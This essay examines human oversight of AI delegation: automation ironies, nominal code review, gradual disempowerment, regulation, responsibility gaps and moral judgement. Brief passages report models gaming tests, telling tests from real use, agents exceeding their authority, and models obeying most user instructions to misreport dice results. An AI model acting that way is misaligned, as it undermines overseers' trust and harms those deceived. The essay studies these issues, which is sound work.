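The bottle factory example is less convincing than the argument it illustrates. Bottles pile up where anyone can see them, so an owner who stays out of his warehouse for six months is at fault for not noticing. He could also have set a limit on stock without understanding the machinery. People lose control because a machine is fast only when serious harm can build up between checks, so they can often make up for being slower by checking more often or making the machine wait.

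Wiener also expected machines to be literal-minded, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Language models are much better at working out what people mean. If the owner asked one to plan his production, it would probably ask how many bottles he was selling. But developers still train models on measurable substitutes for what they want, such as raters' approval or a passed test, and a model can learn to pass the test without solving the problem. Some of the misunderstanding Wiener feared now happens during training, where the user can't see it, instead of in the user's request.

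### Bainbridge on the operator kept for emergencies

Engineers often keep a person beside an automated system in case it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that person may be unable to help. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where an operator watches the controls and takes over in an emergency. An operator who once ran the plant by hand gets out of practice when he only watches it. If he has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

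He also lacks current knowledge of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has to act on very little information. The translator would have similar trouble if the system failed on page 300 of a manual and she hadn't read any of the earlier pages.

Monitoring a machine is difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller may also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the controller can no longer do so.

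Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator must judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, even though managers installed it because it makes those decisions better than he does. She calls this "an impossible task". That goes too far where results are easy to judge. A patient who can't set his own broken leg can tell months later that he still limps. But the difficulty is real where a mistake stays hidden or does its damage at once, and a wrong dose in a leaflet can do both.

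Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators could not be expected to have that experience. The translator is like those first operators, while the trainee who has only ever corrected drafts is like the later ones. Bainbridge may have been too pessimistic about manual skills, since the airline pilots in the simulator study mostly kept theirs. But the pilots also had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, which fits her account better.

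Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and building machines whose failures are obvious. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Running it by hand may have been the best training those operators got.

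### Reading a tenth of the work

Suppose that AI agents make 2,000 changes a day to a company's programs. Its reviewers choose 200 of these at random, read them, and catch 70% of the faults in what they read. The share of all faults that they catch is

(200 / 2,000) × 0.70 = 7%

If one change in a hundred contains a fault, the agents produce 20 faulty changes a day, and the reviewers stop 1.4 of them on average. This oversight is mostly nominal because it rarely affects what goes into the programs, even though the company can truthfully say that people review its agents' work every day. To catch even half of the faults, the reviewers would have to read about 1,430 changes a day. If they read all 2,000 equally well, they would still miss 30% of the faults.

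Reading a random sample of the agents' work is more useful for judging the agents as a whole than for catching individual mistakes. If an update led them to make five times as many mistakes, the reviewers would find about seven a day instead of one or two. They would still miss most of the mistakes, but would probably realise within days that something had changed. This helps only if somebody counts the mistakes and has the authority to stop the agents.

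Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software firm whose managers set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer within a year. Output per engineer had roughly doubled by the tenth month. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

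The company made up the difference largely with AI reviewers, which covered about 19% of changes before and about 84% after. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

For every 100 changes at the start there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a person's written comment rose from about 39 to 65, even though their share fell. People were apparently doing more real reviewing than before, but the number of changes that no person had reviewed rose much faster, from about 11 to 99. From the beginning, people had approved about half of all changes without comment. Some of them may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but some of this oversight was probably nominal even before AI wrote much of the code.

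The available measures don't show a drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and after an AI-written change, programmers were no more likely to make a repair than to add a new feature. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they looked for repairs only within two weeks and had no data on failures that customers experienced. They also studied a single firm, which did not limit its AI spending and where programmers chose when to start using the tools. The automated reviewers may have been good enough, or problems may take longer to appear.

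AI reviewers tend to find the same problems as each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, examined peer reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so adding an AI reviewer to a human panel is a good idea. But replacing the whole panel with AI reviewers would remove much of the variety that makes a panel useful.

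People may also hand peer review over to AI. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing round. He expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers. Until then, he wants reviewers mostly to ignore the prose, because good writing no longer indicates hard work on the research.

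### AI-led work at the laboratories

Companies that develop AI now delegate some of that work to it. Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

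Both figures come from Anthropic. The share of code measures text rather than decisions, so the work of an engineer who specifies a program, rejects two attempts and accepts the third may not be counted. The 26% depends on how "leading" is defined, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also benefits from impressive figures because it sells Claude and wants governments to take rapid progress seriously.

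Even if the true share is half as large, it has grown very quickly. Supervision would have to grow with it, but Anthropic's employees already have too little time to read everything their agents produce. Mistakes in this work can also spread further than a bad translation, because a fault in how one model is trained may affect the models that later help check and build others.

### Limits that don't depend on checking

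A householder who knows nothing about wiring can't check or redo an electrician's work, but a fuse still limits the harm a fault can do. People can limit AI systems in a similar way, by restricting what the systems can read, how much they can spend, and which actions need confirmation. This is an exception to premise 5, because someone who can't judge how a system does its work may still have considerable control over how much damage it can do.

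In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind apply this idea to agents. They recommend stricter limits on authority where people can't undo an action. An agent can draft an email freely because someone can delete the draft, but sending the email or making a financial trade is irreversible. They also recommend finding out how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. This is like asking how many employees one manager can handle, and they note that the answer varies with the task.

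Limits are harder to maintain when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent will comply with any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain unquestioned. They want agents to stop and ask a person when a request is permitted but ambiguous. That would help, but if agents ask too often, their supervisor will soon approve everything.

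Companies also have to know that the limits work in real use as well as in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which their agents had exceeded their authority.

### When institutions stop needing people

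Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government even if no machine rebels.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, boycott or strike. They also do so without trying, because institutions need their work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to attack their neighbours. Firms need customers, and most customers earn their money by working. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

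If AI does most of the work, these reasons weaken at the same time. A government can fund itself by taxing AI companies, and its security forces can use machines that don't refuse orders. Elections may continue, but the government risks less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets much of its money from sources such as oil and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens. Similarly, workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if the employer no longer needs their work.

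In their view, using one institution to repair another only moves the problem. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for that income, which shifts power from them to the government. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money to influence politicians and public opinion. No one has to plan any of this. Each firm or government replaces people because its competitors do, much as Butler's scholar described.

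The mechanism is plausible, but institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners in rich countries often do well politically, largely because they vote. The evidence on oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists still think oil helps dictators stay in power. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

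Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to work, and that its pensioners live among workers the state depends on. They say people easily overlook the influence their work gives them because nobody has seen a society without it. That may be right, but it also means nobody has seen how a state that needed no workers would behave.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters because the early stages would be visible, and people who had lost their jobs but could still vote would have a motive and the means to interrupt the process. They might not succeed, but the scenarios depend on such efforts failing everywhere.

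### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption takes longest, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine. If AI spreads at a similar speed, people will have time to adapt their laws and working practices.

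Narayanan and Kapoor also think engineers can build control into AI systems through restricted permissions, monitoring and fail-safes, so people do not have to approve every step. They expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI. On this view, the translator who sets up the system, tests it and decides what it may send out would still be doing skilled work.

The magazine Prospect finds support for them in radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is good evidence about jobs but weaker evidence about control, because the radiologists in the mammography experiment still had their jobs and often followed wrong suggestions.

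Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, though probably fewer than 10% of people use it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. The executives who used AI for 1.5 hours a week are evidence for this.

The software company that He and colleagues studied offers evidence for both sides. Its gains from AI came slowly, as engineers built up experience, and were small or absent in its older programs, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AI review overtook human review within months. Managers can apparently give up a check much faster than they can learn to use the technology well, so slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people will keep control.

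In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that the social effects of technology are hard to predict. Widespread predictions that AI would be used to manipulate elections have not come true, whereas AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. This unpredictability is a good reason to doubt detailed stories of disempowerment, but also a reason to doubt that people will adapt in time.

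### What would tell the two views apart

Both views predict slow change, so observing it wouldn't show which is right. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens similarly argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Better evidence would come from organisations that have already delegated a great deal, and from what happens to people's power when their work matters less.

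| What to measure | Expected if AI is a normal technology | Expected if people are gradually losing power |
|---|---|---|
| Work spent controlling AI | Grows with the amount delegated | Lags behind, or turns into routine approval |
| How often people overrule AI | Falls only as AI makes fewer mistakes | Falls even when AI makes as many mistakes |
| Trials of working without AI | Organisations can still manage | Recovery takes longer each time |
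| Labour's share of national income | Holds up as people move to new work | Keeps falling |
| Governments that rely less on taxing wages | Stay responsive to voters | Become less responsive |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of this kind, including labour's share of income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Few organisations publish the figures that would help most. A company knows how many changes its employees approved, but it may not know how many they should have rejected unless it plants errors to test them, as airport security does. Trials of working without AI are also rare, because they cost money and may produce embarrassing results.

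### Calls to slow down

If AI is improving faster than people can learn to supervise it, one remedy is to slow the improvement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

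Some employees have been more alarmed than their employers. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone. In October, people from the AI companies, including some who had recently left, testified to New York's city council about the risks.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary when he cited his own company's decision to delay a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. oliviahelens argues that the United States and its allies must keep control of the technology and must not slow their defences while their adversaries improve their means of attack. A slowdown may also suit companies that are already ahead.

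Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a product by itself, but not that it will do so when the delay is expensive. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is a good argument for coordination, since a company that wants to be careful may not be able to if its competitors aren't.

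The argument about adversaries is stronger, because no American agreement binds China. But it depends on the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful systems will control them, and a country that wins the race with systems it can't supervise gains less than it hoped.

Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to develop as fast as the machines' performance. Slowing development would only provide time for this, and a year's delay would help little if companies didn't use it to train reviewers or test whether they could manage without their agents. Outside evaluators would be useful however fast development goes, because they could see things that a company has reason not to publish. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

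### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union has gone further, at least in law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing, but not most used for programming or translation. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

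These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Companies asked for more time partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Meanwhile, employers and lenders can keep reorganising their work around these systems.

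Article 14 deals thoroughly with noticing and correcting errors, but hardly at all with taking the task back. It lets an overseer decide not to use the system, but it doesn't require the organisation to keep anyone who can do the work without it. An employer that has let its recruiters go may be unable to stop the system without halting its hiring. The article also sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch, so a court may have to decide whether catching 7% counts as effective. Until then, overseers may be blamed for mistakes they had little chance of finding.

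Hospitals run their backup generators to test them before a power cut. A regulator could similarly test an employer by requiring it to process a week's job applications without its AI system and counting how many it completes.

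## Decisions that may need a human judge

Some people would object to a hospital letting a machine tell a patient that she was dying, even if the hospital checked its AI systems thoroughly, could switch them off at any time, and kept enough staff to manage without them. They think some tasks belong to people even when a machine does them well, which is a different concern from dependence, misplaced trust or loss of control. If they are right, their objection is a reason to limit delegation that doesn't rest on any of the five premises.

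### Weizenbaum on calculating and judging

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known case for this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. In its most famous role it imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning what people typed into questions. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked for privacy so they could confide in it, and psychiatrists suggested using such programs with patients.

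This horrified Weizenbaum, though not because ELIZA was a poor therapist. He was happy for an autopilot to keep an aircraft on course, but thought that people should not give a computer the task of interviewing psychiatric patients and writing up their profiles, even though he accepted that it could do so. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that judgement takes in things that aren't mathematical, such as emotions. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum as writing that computers might even reach some correct judicial decisions, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

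His argument has roughly these steps:

- Some tasks demand wisdom, which includes judging what matters as well as working out what will happen.
- People gain wisdom by living as human beings among other human beings, which computers can't do.
- A computer therefore has to handle such tasks on grounds that nobody should accept, even when its answer is correct.
- So people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom.

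Some decisions may need a human judge even if computers become more capable. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but that its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns because it would learn about the world differently from a person.

The step about how people gain wisdom is open to doubt. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) agrees that AI systems are not wise, but draws on psychological theories that describe wisdom as a set of abilities, including knowing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking out other people's viewpoints, and recognising uncertainty and change. Many human officials also lack these abilities. None of the abilities obviously requires a human body or a childhood, so engineers might be able to build them into AI systems.

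### A parole decision, a triage order and a letter

A parole board has to estimate how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime and decide how much risk the public should bear for the sake of his freedom. People can later compare the estimate with what happened. Data cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on what people value. Weizenbaum's distinction therefore applies within the parole decision, and is not a reason to keep computers out of all of it.

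A triage nurse in an emergency department decides the order in which doctors see patients, mostly by predicting whose condition will get worse. But after a disaster, when there are too few ventilators, someone must choose between saving the most lives and saving the most years of life. That choice requires wisdom, but once people have made it, applying it mostly requires accuracy, and a machine can do so in seconds. A human judge at the bedside may even do harm, for example by making an exception for a patient who reminds her of her mother.

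A letter of condolence involves no prediction and has no correct answer. Suppose the translator's colleague has lost his wife, and a chatbot could write to him more gracefully than she can. *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. A letter comforts its reader partly because somebody took the trouble to think about him. In 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a mass shooting at another university and disclosed at the end that ChatGPT had helped write the message. Students were angry, and the office apologised.

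According to Front Porch Republic, Weizenbaum also wanted to rule out replacing people in any function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". This explains the letter case better than his argument about wisdom does, since a foolish friend can write a comforting letter. But people have long bought cards with printed verses, and someone who struggles to write may need a machine's help to express what she feels. The letter loses its point only if she also leaves the machine to do the thinking about the person she is writing to.

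Therapy is a harder case, because patients want to get better as well as to feel understood. McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, had asked in his review of the book what could be wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested a therapy chatbot with 210 adults. After four weeks, its users had improved more than people on a waiting list. This is some evidence for McCarthy's side, although a waiting list is a weak comparison. Researchers could also measure whether such therapy changes how patients see themselves, but Weizenbaum offered no evidence that it does.

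### What a worse human judge costs

The best reason to delegate a decision is that even a simple statistical rule can predict as well as an expert or better. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with rules that combined recorded facts such as age or test scores. The rules did about as well as the experts or better in all but one study. Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Rules also always give the same answer for the same facts, while an expert may not.

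This matters most to the people experts make decisions about. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, estimated that New York's parole board could have released more than twice as many prisoners without raising the arrest rate among those it released. If that is right, the board kept many people in prison for no gain in safety. It is hard to be sure, because nobody can observe what a prisoner would have done if the board had released him. Laqueur and Copus dealt with this partly by checking their predictions on people who were refused parole and later left prison when their sentences ended.

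The cost is easy to calculate for triage. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's patients each year need immediate treatment, and that nurses pick out 80 of them while a machine would pick out 90, with no more false alarms. If one in five of the patients they miss dies as a result, then keeping the nurses in charge costs

(90 − 80) × 0.2 = 2 lives a year.

Anyone who wants to keep the nurses in charge for the sake of human judgement has to explain what those two patients get in return.

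Meehl also described when a person should overrule a rule. Suppose a rule predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule. A nurse may likewise notice something that the hospital's software cannot record. But if she treats too many cases as exceptions, she will introduce more errors than she corrects, as the translator with faded skills did.

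People sometimes also overrule a prediction out of mercy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent crimes. The formula gave young offenders high scores because young people reoffend more. Judges often gave them shorter sentences than the scores suggested, apparently because they saw youth as a reason for mercy. They may have been right, and Meehl's comparisons can't show otherwise, because they only measure how accurately people predict.

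### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

Weizenbaum could accept everything Meehl found and still say that a prisoner is owed reasons by someone who can answer for them. Reasons let the prisoner correct a mistake in his record and find out what to do before his next hearing. They also let him dispute the principle behind the decision, for example by asking why being 22, which he can't change, should count against him.

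A simple rule can meet some of these demands better than a parole board. If it gives three points for each earlier conviction, the prisoner can add up his own score and find any mistake. But somebody must justify how the rule treats 22-year-olds, and must have the power to change it if they can't. That person needn't decide every case. A legislature could answer for the rule while an official hears appeals from people who think it has missed an unusual fact that should change the result.

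People can't check a secret rule that is used to judge them. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose owner kept its method secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score he couldn't examine. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 because the score had not been decisive, but it required such reports to carry warnings. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, later found that a formula using only age and number of earlier convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. If so, courts could have used a rule that anyone can check, with little or no loss of accuracy.

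A human judge may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with her decision. But a higher court can question those reasons, and she must apply them to the next case or explain why not. European data protection law similarly lets people challenge automated decisions. It generally bars organisations from making decisions with serious effects by automated means alone, and where exceptions allow this, the people affected can usually ask for a human to reconsider. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a lender can't avoid the law by having an employee sign off on the result.

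### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may sometimes be a responsibility gap, where a machine's decision causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. We usually hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict. If it then harms someone, it seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. Weizenbaum had expected something similar in 1972, when he wrote that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", and that people would then have no basis for challenging it.

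The usual reply is that developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) remain responsible because they chose to use something unpredictable. A man who takes a bad-tempered dog to a playground can foresee that it may bite a child, even if he can't foresee which one. Courts can reason in the same way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

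This reply deals better with compensation than with blame, since a law can make a company pay without proving that anyone was at fault. If a developer tested a triage system carefully and the hospital monitored it, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a particular death, but the same is true when a careful surgeon loses a patient. A more practical difficulty is that many people may each have contributed a little. If one company supplied the data, another trained the model, and the hospital chose the settings, each can blame the others. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who must answer for a system and giving that person the power to change or stop it.

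Naming the wrong person as responsible causes a different injustice. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little real control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

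In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber employed a driver to take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, so she isn't a pure example of Elish's idea. But Uber had given her hours of monitoring with little to do, and Bainbridge had explained decades earlier that people do this kind of work badly.

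Calls for a human judge can backfire. A hospital might respond to critics of its triage system by having a nurse approve every ranking, with twenty seconds for each. The machine would still in effect make the decisions, but the hospital could blame the nurse for them. Unless the nurse has what effective oversight requires, including time and authority, the hospital would be more honest to say that the machine decides and to take responsibility for its decisions.

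### Cheating through a machine

Delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

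In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the results themselves or to have a simple program do it in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people could also choose not to delegate, and about half of those offered a program used it. The shares of people who behaved honestly were almost the same in both experiments.

| How people took part | What they did | Honest participants |
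|---|---|---|
| Reported themselves | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Gave rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Chose examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a goal | Moved a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without spelling out a lie. This is plausible, but the way they counted honesty probably exaggerates the last figure. The dial had seven settings, and they counted only the most accurate one as honest, so they classed anyone who set it one notch away as a partial cheat. Also, no one in these two experiments set a goal for a human assistant, so the effect could come from vagueness rather than from machines. A manager who tells her staff to "hit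 the target" may be avoiding an explicit lie in the same way.

A third study supports this doubt. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions were to cheat, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In a further study, people earned money and reported it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their earnings, slightly less than the 85.0% they told human agents to declare.

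The human and machine agents differed much more. Human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax task. In the die game, reminding the models about fairness barely reduced cheating by most of them. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best, especially when the researchers added it to the end of each user's instructions. But a company can write such a ban only if it has foreseen that kind of cheating. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

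Delegation can also improve people's behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in an experimental game where group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough to a common fund. Choosing an agent's behaviour in advance may help people commit to contributing, whereas the die game gave them nothing to delegate except lying.

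The refusals are the most important result for deciding which tasks to reserve for people. If a minister wants fewer prisoners released before an election, parole officers may refuse, like the translator with the fraudulent contract. With an automated system, the minister might only need to change a setting. That is a reason to keep some officials whom a minister has to persuade, whether or not *Magnifica Humanitas* is right that machines lack a conscience.

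### Whether moral skill needs practice

People can refuse a bad order only if they recognise it as bad, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that this ability takes practice. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she starts from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. A parole officer may know that she should be fair without knowing what fairness requires when a prisoner has behaved well but shows no remorse. On this view, she learns that by handling many such cases and seeing what follows. If a machine handles them instead, she may never develop the skill, or may lose it. Vallor's examples include weapons and the care of sick and elderly people. She also accepts that technology could give people better practice, which she calls moral upskilling.

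Her argument is plausible because moral judgement resembles other skills that people learn by practice and lose through disuse. But that resemblance is most of the evidence for it. No study seems to have followed people for years to see whether delegating moral decisions made them worse at moral judgement. *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that the chatbot's advice swayed people's answers to a moral dilemma, and that people underestimated how much. This is evidence that the advice influenced them at the time, but not that they lost any skill.

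Practice also doesn't guarantee improvement. New York's parole board had plenty of practice, but its feedback was one-sided, because it heard when someone it had released committed a crime but could never see that someone it refused would have committed none. Weizenbaum himself thought that many surgeons, after years of treating patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way. So a court that wants to preserve its judges' moral skill would have to show them how their decisions turned out, as well as give them cases to decide. It could have them decide a sample of cases before they see the machine's assessment, then discuss the disagreements.

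### What people want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant considered one from each area. Participants rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

People were most willing to delegate travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). In that last area, 32% wanted the machine to do nothing, compared with 10% for travel. Across all areas, people chose to hand over the whole task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. They trusted a human worker about as much as a team of humans and AI, and trusted AI alone somewhat less.

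People who worried that delegating a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less of it, but the link was weak. Each extra point of worry was associated with a drop of only 0.08 in desired delegation on the 0 to 4 scale, while each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with a rise of 0.47. Wheeler and colleagues also emphasise a wish for "bounded autonomy", in which a machine does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet when people described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8% of answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what it did. Others may have taken this for granted.

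The survey respondents were unusually keen on AI. About 62% had a positive attitude to it, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. They also judged imaginary systems that hadn't made any mistakes. The survey asked them about delegating their own tasks, so it can't show whether a prisoner would want his parole board to delegate, and his wishes matter more than the board members' sense of fulfilment.

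### When to reserve a decision

Three considerations give people some reason to reserve a decision, but they support different kinds of human involvement.

- **Reversibility.** If nobody can undo a mistake, people should allow time for a second opinion. But this favours a human judge only if she makes fewer serious mistakes than the machine, and in triage she may make more.
- **Need for reasons.** If a decision seriously affects someone who may want to dispute it, a person should be able to explain it and have the power to change it. That person may be the author of a rule or may hear appeals, and needn't make every decision.
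- **Value of doing it oneself.** Some tasks are worth doing partly because a particular person does them, as with the letter of condolence. Here a better machine is beside the point.

Tomašev and colleagues add that some tasks have no objective standard of success. Someone who asks for a "compelling" logo has to say what she finds compelling. They also think people may never let agents make moral decisions without supervision. Their caution is reasonable, but a decision such as parole combines a moral question with a prediction, so people can often keep the moral question for themselves and delegate the prediction.

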